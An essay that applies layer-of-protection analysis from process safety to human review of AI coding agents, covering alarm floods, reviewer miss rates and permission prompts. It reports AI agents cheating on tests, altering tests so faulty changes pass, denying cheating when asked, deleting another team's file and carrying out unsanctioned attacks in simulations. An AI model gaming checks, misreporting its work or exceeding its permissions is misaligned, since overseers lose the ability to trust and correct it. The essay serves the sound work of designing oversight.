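# When human review of AI output can be credited as an independent protection layer

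## How layer-of-protection analysis works and what it asks of an operator

Chemical companies, refineries and fuel depots use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to judge whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident. A small team picks one accident, estimates how often its cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails. If the result is higher than the frequency the company has decided it can tolerate, the plant needs another safeguard or a better one.

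Some safeguards are automatic, such as a relief valve, while others depend on a person, such as an alarm that tells an operator to stop a pump. Process engineers have fairly strict rules about when they may count that person as protection and how much protection they may credit. These rules matter outside chemical plants because many organisations now use human review, in which a person checks an AI system's output or proposed action before it takes effect and can stop or correct it. Organisations that count this review as a layer of protection are making the same kind of claim that a plant makes about its operator, and they can use the plant's rules to test it.

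### Where the method came from

Engineers developed LOPA partly to settle arguments about safeguards. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), describes how people sometimes settled these questions "simply by the loudness or persistence of an individual". CCPS, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, suggested a numerical approach in a 1993 book on automatic safety systems. Several companies then worked out their own versions, which differed in detail but shared a core that included specific rules for which safeguards count and default figures for how often they fail. The 2001 book put the method into a common form, and its use then spread quickly. *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* puts the likely number of analyses at several million. CCPS's later *Guidelines for Initiating Events and Independent Protection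 Layers* (2015) grew out of a project to lengthen the list of causes and safeguards that analysts could use.

Two international standards supplement the books. IEC 61511 covers instrumented safety systems, typically a sensor, some logic and a valve that bring a process to a safe state. IEC 62682 covers alarms. Inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, use both, as HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains. IEC 62682 requires a plant to sort its alarms into classes. An alarm that the plant relies on to prevent a major accident goes into a class that requires extra documentation, training, maintenance and testing.

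### The arithmetic, on one tank

A scenario begins with an initiating event, the failure or error that starts the accident sequence. A demand is an occasion when a safeguard has to work or, in the words of CCPS's glossary, "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail". The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the safeguard fails when a demand occurs, so a PFD of 0.1 means one failure in ten demands. Credit is the risk reduction an analyst may claim, so a PFD of 0.1 is a tenfold credit. Analysts may claim credit only for an independent protection layer (IPL), a safeguard that can stop the scenario on its own and is unaffected by the initiating event or by the failure of any other credited safeguard.

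A hypothetical petrol tank receives 100 deliveries a year. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic. Before each delivery, a planner works out how much room is left in the tank. Once in 100 deliveries, the planner makes an error that would overfill the tank if nothing stopped the delivery, so there is one initiating event a year. Two safeguards can prevent the overfill. The first is a high-level alarm in the control room, where an operator, who is not the planner, should stop the delivery. The second is an automatic trip, which has its own sensor and should close its own inlet valve.

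| What has to go wrong | Assumed value | Resulting frequency per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner overestimates the room in the tank | 1 in 100 deliveries | 1 |
| Operator's response to the alarm fails | PFD 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Automatic trip fails | PFD 0.01 | 0.001 |

The tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. Suppose the company tolerates one overflow in 10,000 years. It then needs one more layer, with a PFD of 0.1 or better, to reduce the frequency by a factor of ten. The table also shows that without credit for the operator's alarm response, the expected frequency rises tenfold, to once in 100 years.

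Real analyses have more terms. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which a group of regulators, companies and trade unions wrote for petrol depots, gives a general formula. In slightly compressed form it is

f = Σᵢ ( fᵢ × Pᵢ × PFDᵢ₁ × PFDᵢ₂ × … )

Here fᵢ is the frequency of initiating event i, and the PFDs are those of the layers that protect against it. Pᵢ combines the probabilities of the surrounding circumstances, such as the vapour igniting or somebody standing nearby. The team sums over every initiating event it can find, since a tank can overflow because of a stuck gauge or a wrongly opened valve as well as bad planning.

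The inputs are rough. In the original form of the method, analysts round each one to the nearest power of ten and use conservative rules to avoid making the plant look safer than it is. Most of these rules determine what can be counted as a layer in the formula.

### What counts as a protection layer

HSE requires every layer to be effective, independent and auditable. Other lists are longer. The one in the glossary from P2SAC, a process safety centre at Purdue University, adds reliability, control over access to the safeguard, and management of later changes to it.

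To be effective, a layer must include a way to detect the danger, work out what to do, and do it in time to stop the accident without help. A high-level alarm, even with its own sensor, is only part of a layer because it does not stop the flow of petrol. A written procedure is not a layer either, because it cannot detect a hazard or close a valve. Analysts may assign a lower probability of failure to a person who follows a good procedure, but they may not count the procedure as a separate safeguard.

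Multiplying the PFDs of two safeguards is valid only if the safeguards are independent. The chance that both fail is the chance that A fails times the chance that B fails *given that A has failed*. An analyst who multiplies the two ordinary PFDs is assuming that A's failure doesn't change the chance that B fails. This may be close to true for a relief valve and an operator, but it usually isn't for two tasks that fall to the same operator.

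The tank example shows how large this error can be. Suppose the company tries to close its tenfold gap by adding another alarm, which has its own sensor but sounds at the same desk. The new alarm also has a PFD of 0.1, so multiplying the PFDs gives an overflow frequency of one in 10,000 years, which meets the target. Now suppose the operator is away from the desk on 5% of demands and, when present, independently misses each alarm one time in 19. Each alarm still fails one time in ten, as claimed, but both go unanswered on about 5.3% of demands, rather than the 1% that multiplication predicts. The tank therefore overflows about once in 1,900 years, less than a twofold improvement instead of the tenfold one the company needed. Testing the alarms one at a time would not have revealed this shortfall.

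The 2007 edition of HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* acknowledges the same weakness in its worked example of a petrol tank. The example has three initiating events: a miscalculation of the room in the tank (0.052 a year), a delivery routed to the wrong tank (0.0052 a year) and a faulty level gauge (0.0006 a year). The two protection layers are the operator's response to alarms from the gauge, with a PFD of 0.1, and the response to an alarm from a separate float switch, with a PFD of 0.017. The example gives the gauge alarms no credit when the initiating event is a faulty gauge, because a broken gauge cannot warn of its own failure. After allowing for factors such as ignition and people nearby, the estimated frequency is about 0.5 fatal explosions per million years, against a limit of one.

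They then note that both layers depend on operators, and that a major distraction across the site could defeat both. The example's calculation leaves this possibility out. If it were included, and the response to the float-switch alarm failed one time in ten when the gauge alarms had already gone unanswered, the result would be about 2.8 per million years, nearly three times the limit.

Mistakes of this kind were common. When HSE reviewed early analyses from fuel depots after the 2005 Buncefield fire, it found that analysts had set human error probabilities too low and counted the benefit of human tasks twice. For simple analyses, HSE treats two proposed layers as one if they share a sensor, a valve or a person. A team that wants credit for partial independence has to justify it with a more detailed study, such as a fault tree, which traces how combinations of smaller failures produce the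 large one.

Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, goes further, saying that LOPA is not well suited to complex systems because heavy dependence between failures breaks its assumptions. This seems right, and it applies to AI too. When a reviewer relies on the same AI system for both an output and its explanation, simply multiplying the failure probabilities is already questionable.

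A layer must also be dependable, meaning that it achieves the PFD used in the calculation. For equipment, the PFD is approximately the rate of hidden dangerous failures times half the interval between tests. A valve that develops such a fault once in 50 years, and that technicians test every year, has a PFD of 0.02 × ½ = 0.01. Testing it twice as often halves the PFD. For an operator, Chambers explains, engineers use the human error probability per demand as the PFD. That probability depends on the task and the conditions rather than on a test interval, and Chambers lists as an open difficulty how to establish that operators keep performing as well as analysts first estimated.

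For a layer to be auditable, HSE therefore wants the plant to know how it could degrade, what to check, how often, and how to confirm that the checks are done rigorously enough. For layers that include people, HSE calls for more than inspecting training records. It also wants some form of testing analogous to the functional test of a piece of hardware.

### The operator as one link in a chain

The safeguard that engineers often call "the operator" has four parts: a sensor that detects the deviation, an annunciator (the horn, light or screen message) that reports it, the operator, and a final element such as a valve or pump that changes what the process does. HSE divides the operator's part into observing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning a response and carrying it out. Chambers shortens the requirement to "detect – think – do", and adds that companies claiming credit for operators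 often consider only the detecting.

Failure probabilities multiply across layers but roughly add within a layer, because a layer fails if any part of it fails. If a sensor fails on 1% of demands, an annunciator on 1%, an operator on 5% and a valve on 2%, the response as a whole fails on nearly 9%. Even with an operator who never errs, it would fail on about 4%. In the 2007 example, the float-switch alarm's failure probability of 0.017 is the sum of 0.007 for the alarm equipment and 0.01 for the people who respond to it.

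So the whole chain has to qualify, and it has to be separate from everything else in the scenario. Chambers lists cases in which HSE would refuse credit, including when the operator stops the process through a valve that belongs to another layer, relies on the sensor and display of the normal control system, or has other demands on their time. The last case involves no shared equipment, but it still makes the response to the alarm depend on whatever else is happening on the site.

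In human review, the corresponding chain consists of something that brings a defective output to the reviewer's notice, the reviewer's judgement, and a control that stops or corrects the output. An organisation that has measured only how well its reviewers spot errors has not measured whether defective outputs come to their notice or whether the control works.

### The usual credit and its conditions

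The default PFD for an operator's response to an alarm is 0.1. IEC 61511 gives that figure as typical, and HSE treats it as the lowest a plant may claim for an ordinary alarm. The figure covers the whole chain from sensor to valve. To claim more than a tenfold risk reduction, a company must design, assess and manage the alarm and the response together as a safety system under IEC 61511. Practitioners disagree about whether 0.1 is too generous or too strict.

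In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) explain that this figure means people respond correctly at least nine times out of ten. Bridges and Dowell, who were among the 2001 book's primary authors, favour using people as protection layers because a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. For a reviewer of AI output, the counterpart of the PFD is the miss rate, the share of defective outputs that the reviewer lets through. A tenfold credit therefore requires the reviewer to catch at least nine in ten defective outputs. The share of all outputs that turn out fine does not measure this, and it can be very high even when the reviewer catches nothing.

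Nobody gets the 0.1 merely by having a person in the room. Taken together, HSE's guidance and the criteria that Bridges and colleagues draw from the 2015 CCPS book come down to five conditions:

1. The operator gets a clear signal. The alarm has high priority, points plainly to the hazard, and stands out among the many other alarms that may be sounding.
2. There is enough time. The operator can observe, diagnose, plan and act before the process passes the point of no return. HSE tells analysts to think here of new staff, and of experienced staff who have never met this particular alarm.
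3. The response is independent of the cause. It does not use the sensor or valve whose failure started the event, and in a simple analysis a person whose own mistake started it gets no credit for catching it.
4. The operator has the training, the instructions and the power to act. The correct response is in the operating instructions, operators practise it, and someone able to carry it out is always there. HSE advises caution about any credit where the operator might have to consult a supervisor before deciding.
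5. Somebody has tested the response. Bridges and colleagues report that some organisations claim 0.1 because they have a procedure and a training programme, and they reject this. They accept several kinds of validation but prefer drills, in which an observer times the response and records whether the operator took the right action before it was too late.

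## Describing the scenario in which the reviewer must act

A team cannot judge a safeguard until it knows what the safeguard has to stop. The glossary entry *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* from AIChE, the engineers' institute to which CCPS belongs, defines the method as analysing one "cause-consequence pair" at a time. AIChE also has the team settle that pair, and how often the cause occurs, before it looks for protection layers.

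### One cause, one consequence, one act

The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reads CCPS's rules as allowing a team to add up finished scenarios but not to pool their causes in a single calculation at the start, as teams are often tempted to do. The causes have to be kept separate because different causes disable different safeguards. A faulty gauge, for example, can disable its own alarm. A coding agent, meaning an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, may write a faulty change by mistake, or it may alter the automated tests so that a faulty change passes. The tests protect only against the mistake, so each cause needs its own calculation.

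"A human reviews the output" is a common description of a safeguard, but it is too vague to credit because it specifies no cause, consequence or act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, observe that people often propose human oversight, but what it should involve is "typically unspecified". They offer a template for specifying, among other things, what signals the overseer receives, how often they arrive, what rule the overseer uses to decide, and what the overseer can then do. When they filled it in for a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the problem to the other. They tried the template in four fields to see whether it was workable and useful, but this is not evidence that reviewers who use it catch more errors.

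A usable description might say that a coding agent writes a change that removes the permission check on customer records, the company releases the change, and strangers can then read the records. To prevent this, a reviewer must notice the missing check and reject the change before anyone merges it into the company's shared code. Stating the act this exactly makes it clear that a reviewer who notices the missing check and comments on it, but approves the change anyway, has failed.

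Some harms have no single identifiable cause. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, modelled a generic AI company whose coding agent works on the company's own software. They decided against fault trees and similar methods partly because these assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. In a gradual loss, exceptions to the permission rules pile up, staff drop monitoring rules that have not caught anything, and the same reviewers face more and more changes. Carlucci and colleagues also note that there are no past catastrophes of this kind from which to estimate a frequency. LOPA needs both a clear triggering event and a frequency estimate, so it is probably the wrong tool for gradual loss of control. These problems are much less serious for defective code changes, which are common enough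 for a company to count.

### Four ways to arrange a review

The same person reading the same code can be a strong safeguard or no safeguard, depending on where in the process the review happens. Most cases fit one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What reaches the reviewer | What happens if the reviewer does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold point | Every output, before it takes effect | The output does not take effect |
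| Review of flagged items | Only the outputs that a separate check picks out | Unflagged outputs take effect; flagged ones may wait or go ahead, depending on the design |
| Live supervision | An agent's actions as they happen | The agent carries on |
| Audit after the effect | Finished work or its records, often a sample | The effect stands |

At a hold point, nothing takes effect until a person approves it. An absent reviewer therefore causes delay rather than harm, and the dangerous failure is approving a defective output. The company that Carlucci and colleagues describe has a hold point, since a person ordinarily reviews the agent's code before it enters the shared codebase.

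When people review only flagged items, the separate check is the sensor in the chain. Suppose it flags 80% of defective outputs and the reviewer catches 95% of those. Together they stop 76% of the defects and miss 24%, although the reviewer misses only 5% of the defects they see. Like an alarm and its operator, the check and the reviewer make up a single layer. A rule in the modelled company similarly lets the agent run commands on an approved list and requires a person's approval for most others. A harmful command that fits the list never reaches a person, so the rule is not a hold point for every command.

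Under live supervision, by contrast, the agent keeps acting unless somebody interrupts it, so a supervisor who is away, distracted or slow provides no protection. Organisations can end up with this arrangement without choosing it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of people who use its coding agent. As users gained experience, they moved from checking each action towards automatic approval, and they interrupted more often when something looked unusual. That may be a sensible way to work, but if a company has claimed credit for a hold point and its staff have switched on automatic approval, the safeguard in the analysis no longer exists.

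An audit comes too late to prevent one consequence but may come in time to prevent another. According to the website LLMBase, OpenAI's monitoring system examines its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of completion, and about 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts that people then had to review. Such a review cannot prevent the loss of a database that an agent deleted during the session, but it may still stop the company from releasing a bad change the next morning that the agent merged. So the team has to specify which consequence the review is meant to prevent before it can say whether the review is an audit or a hold point.

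Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which stops or corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and leads to retraining or redesign. Audits can also serve as systemic oversight and make defects rarer over time. In a LOPA, the team should count that improvement in the frequency of the initiating event and not count it again as a protection layer.

### The running example

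The rest of the analysis uses one invented company, and every number for it is an assumption. The company's AI agent writes 4,800 code changes a year. The initiating event is a change with a serious defect, and the consequence is that the defect reaches the live service. The reviewer can prevent this by rejecting or correcting the change at a hold point before anyone merges it. Automated tests run before the reviewer sees the change.

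| Step | Assumed value | Number per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent writes a change | | 4,800 |
| The change has a serious defect | 1 in 200 | 24 |
| The automated tests miss the defect | 1 in 10 | 2.4 |

The agent repairs the changes that the tests stop and submits them again, so reviewers still read about 4,800 changes a year. Of these, 2.4 have a serious defect, or 1 in 2,000. If four reviewers share the work equally, each reads 1,200 changes a year and meets a serious defect about once in 20 months, which makes it hard for anyone to stay attentive.

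The example assumes that the tests have the same chance of catching every defect. Suppose instead that in one of the 24 cases the agent has altered the tests to let its change through. The tests then catch nine in ten of the other 23 defects but miss this one, so 2.3 + 1 = 3.3 defects a year reach the reviewers, over a third more than the original 2.4.

### Low demand and high demand

HSE distinguishes safeguards by how often they have to work. A safeguard operates in low-demand mode if it faces no more than one demand a year, and in high-demand mode if it faces more. IEC 61511 uses the same threshold (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025, *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*). The standard also recognises a continuous mode, in which the safeguard keeps the process safe as part of normal running.

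A reviewer faces a demand only when a defective output arrives, so the reviewers in the example carry out 4,800 reviews a year but face 2.4 demands. That still puts them in high-demand mode. They would drop to one demand a year only if the agent produced serious defects in no more than 1 in 480 changes, or 1 in 4,800 without the tests. Organisations mostly use AI where there is a lot of work to do, so review of its output will usually be in high-demand mode, although an AI system that drafts one safety report a year is an exception.

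A team cannot avoid high-demand mode by dividing the defects into many narrow scenarios, each with less than one demand a year, because the mode depends on the total demands on the safeguard. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* describes an oil and gas project in which a pressure safeguard faced about 22 demands a year from three different sources. The analysts had expected low-demand mode until they talked to people who ran similar plants. King's figures from specialists suggest that up to 10% of such safeguards in process plants may operate in high-demand mode, often without the analysts realising it.

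The distinction matters because the usual arithmetic breaks down for equipment at high demand. King takes a device that develops a dangerous fault once in 25 years, or 0.04 times a year, and that technicians test annually. Its PFD is 0.04 × ½ = 0.02. With one demand in ten years, the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year, which is reasonable. With 100 demands a year, the same multiplication gives two accidents a year from a device that fails once in 25 years, which is impossible. The corrected formula is

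H = λ (1 − e^(−DT/2))

where H is the accident frequency, λ the rate of dangerous faults, D the demand rate and T the interval between tests. When demands are rare, this reduces to the familiar D × λT/2. When they are frequent, H levels off at λ, because the accidents cannot outnumber the faults. HSE accordingly restricts the simple PFD formula to equipment that faces at most one demand a year and at most two demands per test interval. In King's case, the wrong method was on the safe side: it called for a more expensive safeguard than the plant needed.

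A broken valve stays broken until the next demand reveals the fault and somebody repairs it, so each fault leads to one accident, and the valve's failure rate limits the number of accidents. This limit does not apply to reviewers. A reviewer's lapse usually lasts for one change, and the next defective change brings a fresh chance of error, so a reviewer who misses one defect in ten will let through about 10 in 100 and 100 in 1,000. Some failures do persist, for example when a reviewer has never learned to recognise a certain kind of defect. Even then the limit does not apply, because a missed defect, unlike a burst vessel, may stay hidden for months while the reviewer lets through every other defect of that kind.

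For human review, then, multiplying the demand rate by the miss rate remains the right calculation. The result has no upper limit, so a company that makes twice as many changes of the same quality, with the same miss rate, will have twice as many defects in the live service. However, the result enters the analysis differently. Lundteigen and colleagues describe LOPA as a method designed for low-demand safeguards, and suggest that the failure of a high-demand safeguard can enter it as an initiating event. For review, that event is "a serious defect passes the reviewer", with a frequency per year. The team then looks for later protection, such as a gradual release that the company can reverse.

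### How often AI systems produce the initiating failure

The assumed defect rate of 1 in 200 matters as much to the result as anything the reviewer does, and real rates vary widely. Some of the best recent figures are for cheating, in which an agent passes the check on its work without doing the job properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates at the high end of the range, with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

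In 4,800 jobs, a cheating rate of 0.8% means about 38 cases, and a rate of 62.8% means about 3,000. These numbers are not suitable for direct use in a LOPA, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than sampling them from a company's work, and a cheat is not always a serious defect. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even so, the rates differ nearly eightyfold between models, so the choice of model can matter more than the tenfold credit a company hopes to claim for its reviewers. The developer's name is a poor guide to a model's rate, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

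Instructions also change how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode and audited all 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, but four models cheated more under stricter instructions. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system, so a reviewer who had learned to look for the first kind might miss the second.

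A company cannot find its own rate by asking the model. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

The rate may also vary from week to week. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Defects may therefore arrive in clusters at a company whose agents share their work. An average of 2.4 a year could be two years without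 defects followed by seven in a week, several of them copies of one that a reviewer had already let through.

A new model can also invalidate an old estimate. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the new model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Carlucci and colleagues warn that an upgrade changes an agent's behaviour overnight, while the monitoring keeps the settings that suited the old model. A company therefore needs to re-estimate the initiating rate whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the way agents share work. If an upgrade in the running example raised the defect rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, and the tests still missed one defect in ten, the reviewers would face 24 serious defects a year instead of 2.4.

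## Checking that the reviewer gets a clear signal

Once a team has settled what the reviewer must stop, it must work out how the reviewer would know when to act. A plant operator gets credit for responding to an alarm, but the four reviewers in the running example have no equivalent. They read 4,800 changes a year, of which an average of 2.4 have a serious defect, and they get no signal showing which ones.

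### What counts as an alarm

*Alarm management*, a Human Factors 101 web page by a former HSE inspector, defines an alarm as a sound or visible sign of an equipment fault, a process deviation or another abnormal condition that requires a person to respond. The former inspector adds that every alarm needs a defined response. If nobody can say what the operator should do, the signal should not be an alarm. HSE suggests that plants may simply log events that do not deserve the operator's attention.

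For alarms that protect against accidents, engineers usually consult *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) publishes the guide, now in its fourth edition. According to HSE's summary of it, a safety-related alarm must be obvious, differ from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay in view for as long as it is active. The operator needs a written response that is simple, obvious and the same every time, and training to carry it out. The plant must also state the workload and performance it expects of the operator, and verify both.

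HSE calls an alarm system "safety-related" when the risk reduction claimed for it is more than tenfold. A company that wants only the usual tenfold credit for its reviewers therefore doesn't have to meet every item on the list, but the list is still the best available description of a clear signal. The hardest item for AI review to meet is probably the requirement that the response be the same every time. An operator who hears the high-level alarm stops the delivery, whereas a reviewer who opens a code change has to decide whether to approve or reject it.

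### How plants lose the signal

On 24 July 1994, lightning upset the process at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. According to Human Factors 101, alarms arrived for several hours, more than one every two or three seconds. Several operators failed to recognise that liquid was building up in a vessel. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on, or about one every five seconds each. The vessel overfilled, and the explosion that followed caused about £48 million of damage.

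Engineers call this an alarm flood. Poor prioritization was also part of the problem at Milford Haven. Most of the 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, although many only gave information, and nothing distinguished the safety-critical ones. HSE's investigators recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rely on an operator's response to a control-system alarm. As a regulator, the former inspector took the same view, which is stricter than LOPA, which allows some credit for the response.

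*Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) reports on a survey for HSE of 15 chemical and power plants and 96 control-room operators. The survey concluded that problems like those at the Milford Haven refinery were widespread and that companies could prevent them. Alarm floods are also normal in nuclear plants, where EPRI's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003) describes hundreds of alarms in the first several minutes after a reactor trips.

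Nuisance alarms and standing alarms also weaken the signal on ordinary days. A nuisance alarm sounds when no response is necessary, for example because an instrument is faulty, and a standing alarm stays on for long periods. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) describes a petrochemical plant where one alarm went off 921 times in a week, about once every 11 minutes. Nine alarms produced 85% of the alarm activity, and 30 were permanently on. After the company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, the alarm rate fell by 26% and the number of standing alarms fell to eight.

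The Energy Institute also compares EEMUA's benchmarks with actual figures from the software company Matrikon.

| | EEMUA benchmark | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Average standing alarms | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Share of alarms with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

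The actual figures may be too pessimistic. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) gives an industry average of two to four alarms every ten minutes, while Matrikon's daily figures are equivalent to eight to fourteen. Both exceed EEMUA's benchmark of one.

Operators adapt to a poor signal by ignoring it. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, they routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day, and the plant habitually ran beyond its alarm limits (Hunter, Henderson and Embrey, 2015, *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries*). An alarm no longer meant that anything was abnormal. An explosion at the plant in 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks.

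Asking operators whether an alarm is useful is an unreliable way to find bad alarms. Atkinson tested a questionnaire that EEMUA recommends, in which operators label each alarm as requiring action, requiring a check, worth noting, of little use, or a nuisance. Thirteen qualified operators from one plant went through the same simulated emergency. For one of the 28 alarms, five chose "action", three "check", four "noted" and one "nuisance". The group's overall agreement was 0.175 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. A second group in a different exercise scored 0.196. If a company asks one experienced reviewer whether its warnings are clear, the next reviewer may well disagree.

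A low alarm rate isn't enough either. Hunter and colleagues point out that alarm-counting software rarely shows whether the operator can respond to a particular critical alarm, especially during a serious upset. They developed a review that takes about 15 minutes per alarm and checks whether the operator can notice it, keep it in view as others arrive, diagnose the cause, plan a response and carry it out.

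### How missed responses increase with the number of alarms

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of human error from the task and its conditions. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983), which engineers often call NUREG/CR-1278, does this for nuclear power plants. For alarm floods, one of its tables gives the chance that an operator fails to respond to any one alarm when several sound close together.

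| Alarms sounding close together | Average chance of missing any one of them |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 11–15 | 0.10 |
| 16–20 | 0.15 |
| 21–40 | 0.20 |
| More than 40 | 0.25 |

These are expert estimates rather than counts of missed alarms, so the exact values are not very reliable. They also cover only the step from the alarm to the start of a response, in a control room with trained staff. That is partly why the failure probability for a single alarm is a thousand times lower than the usual 0.1 for the whole chain from sensor to valve. How the estimates rise with the number of alarms is more useful than the exact values. Going from one alarm to ten multiplies the estimated chance of a miss by 500, and with about a dozen alarms the failure probability of this step alone reaches 0.1.

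### Why a hold point calls for inspection

A hold point sends every item to the reviewer, so an item's arrival does not signal a problem. The one change in 2,000 that has a serious defect looks like the rest of the queue, has the same priority, and requires a response that the reviewer rarely has to give.

The reviewer's task is therefore inspection, like screening luggage for weapons, rather than responding to an alarm. The usual PFD of 0.1 applies to people who respond to alarms, so a company can't use it for its reviewers without evidence that they perform as well.

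Laboratory experiments suggest that reviewers will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, because people who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

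In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that many such misses are slips of the hand. People get used to pressing "no" and press it before they have finished looking. When volunteers could correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. A reviewer who can withdraw an approval before the change goes live may get some of the same benefit, but only for slips they notice.

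Neither experiment involved code, and neither used targets nearly as rare as one in 2,000, so the results shouldn't be used to estimate a reviewer's miss rate. They do give a strong reason not to measure reviewers on a test in which half the items are bad.

### Permission prompts as alarms that are nearly always false

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Such a prompt resembles an alarm more than a review queue does, because it interrupts the user and requires a decision about one action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%.

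If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But the prompts have the main features of a bad alarm system. Users face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, whereas EEMUA's benchmark would allow 48 in an eight-hour day. Nearly all of the prompts need only a click, and the dangerous one looks like the others.

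Users have also switched off permission prompts, as operators do with alarms they no longer trust. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts disabled.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers to find out whether the remaining clicks involved any checking. Partway through each tester's coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers rejected the command 143 times (13.6%). The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

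As a protection layer, these testers had a PFD of 0.86, which reduces risk by a factor of less than 1.2. They had less to lose than in ordinary work because the code was not their own, but they also knew they were being evaluated, and the command was an obvious one. The decline over a session fits the idea that people learn to click from seeing harmless prompts, although tiredness would also produce it. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since users get more out of an agent that interrupts them less. Even so, none of these caveats could plausibly close the gap between 13.6% and the 90% that a tenfold credit requires.

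The same users behave differently when the agent presents a plan for approval, rejecting 39% of them. Plans arrive less often and contain more information about what the agent intends to do, which may make them easier to judge. But users also reject plans because they prefer a different design, so the 39% figure does not show that they catch more dangerous actions at that stage.

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks risky kinds of action before they run. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. On 14 August 2026, the company began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

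The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

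In alarm-management terms, the company removed a nuisance alarm. This seems right for routine commands, and the company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Flags that could serve as an alarm

An organisation can make inspection something like alarm response again by giving the reviewer a flag that appears only when something seems wrong. Whether this helps depends largely on false alarms. "False-alarm rate" can mean the share of sound items that are flagged, which is what developers usually publish, or the share of flags that are false, which is what the reviewer experiences. When defects are rare, most flags can be false even if only a tiny share of sound items is flagged.

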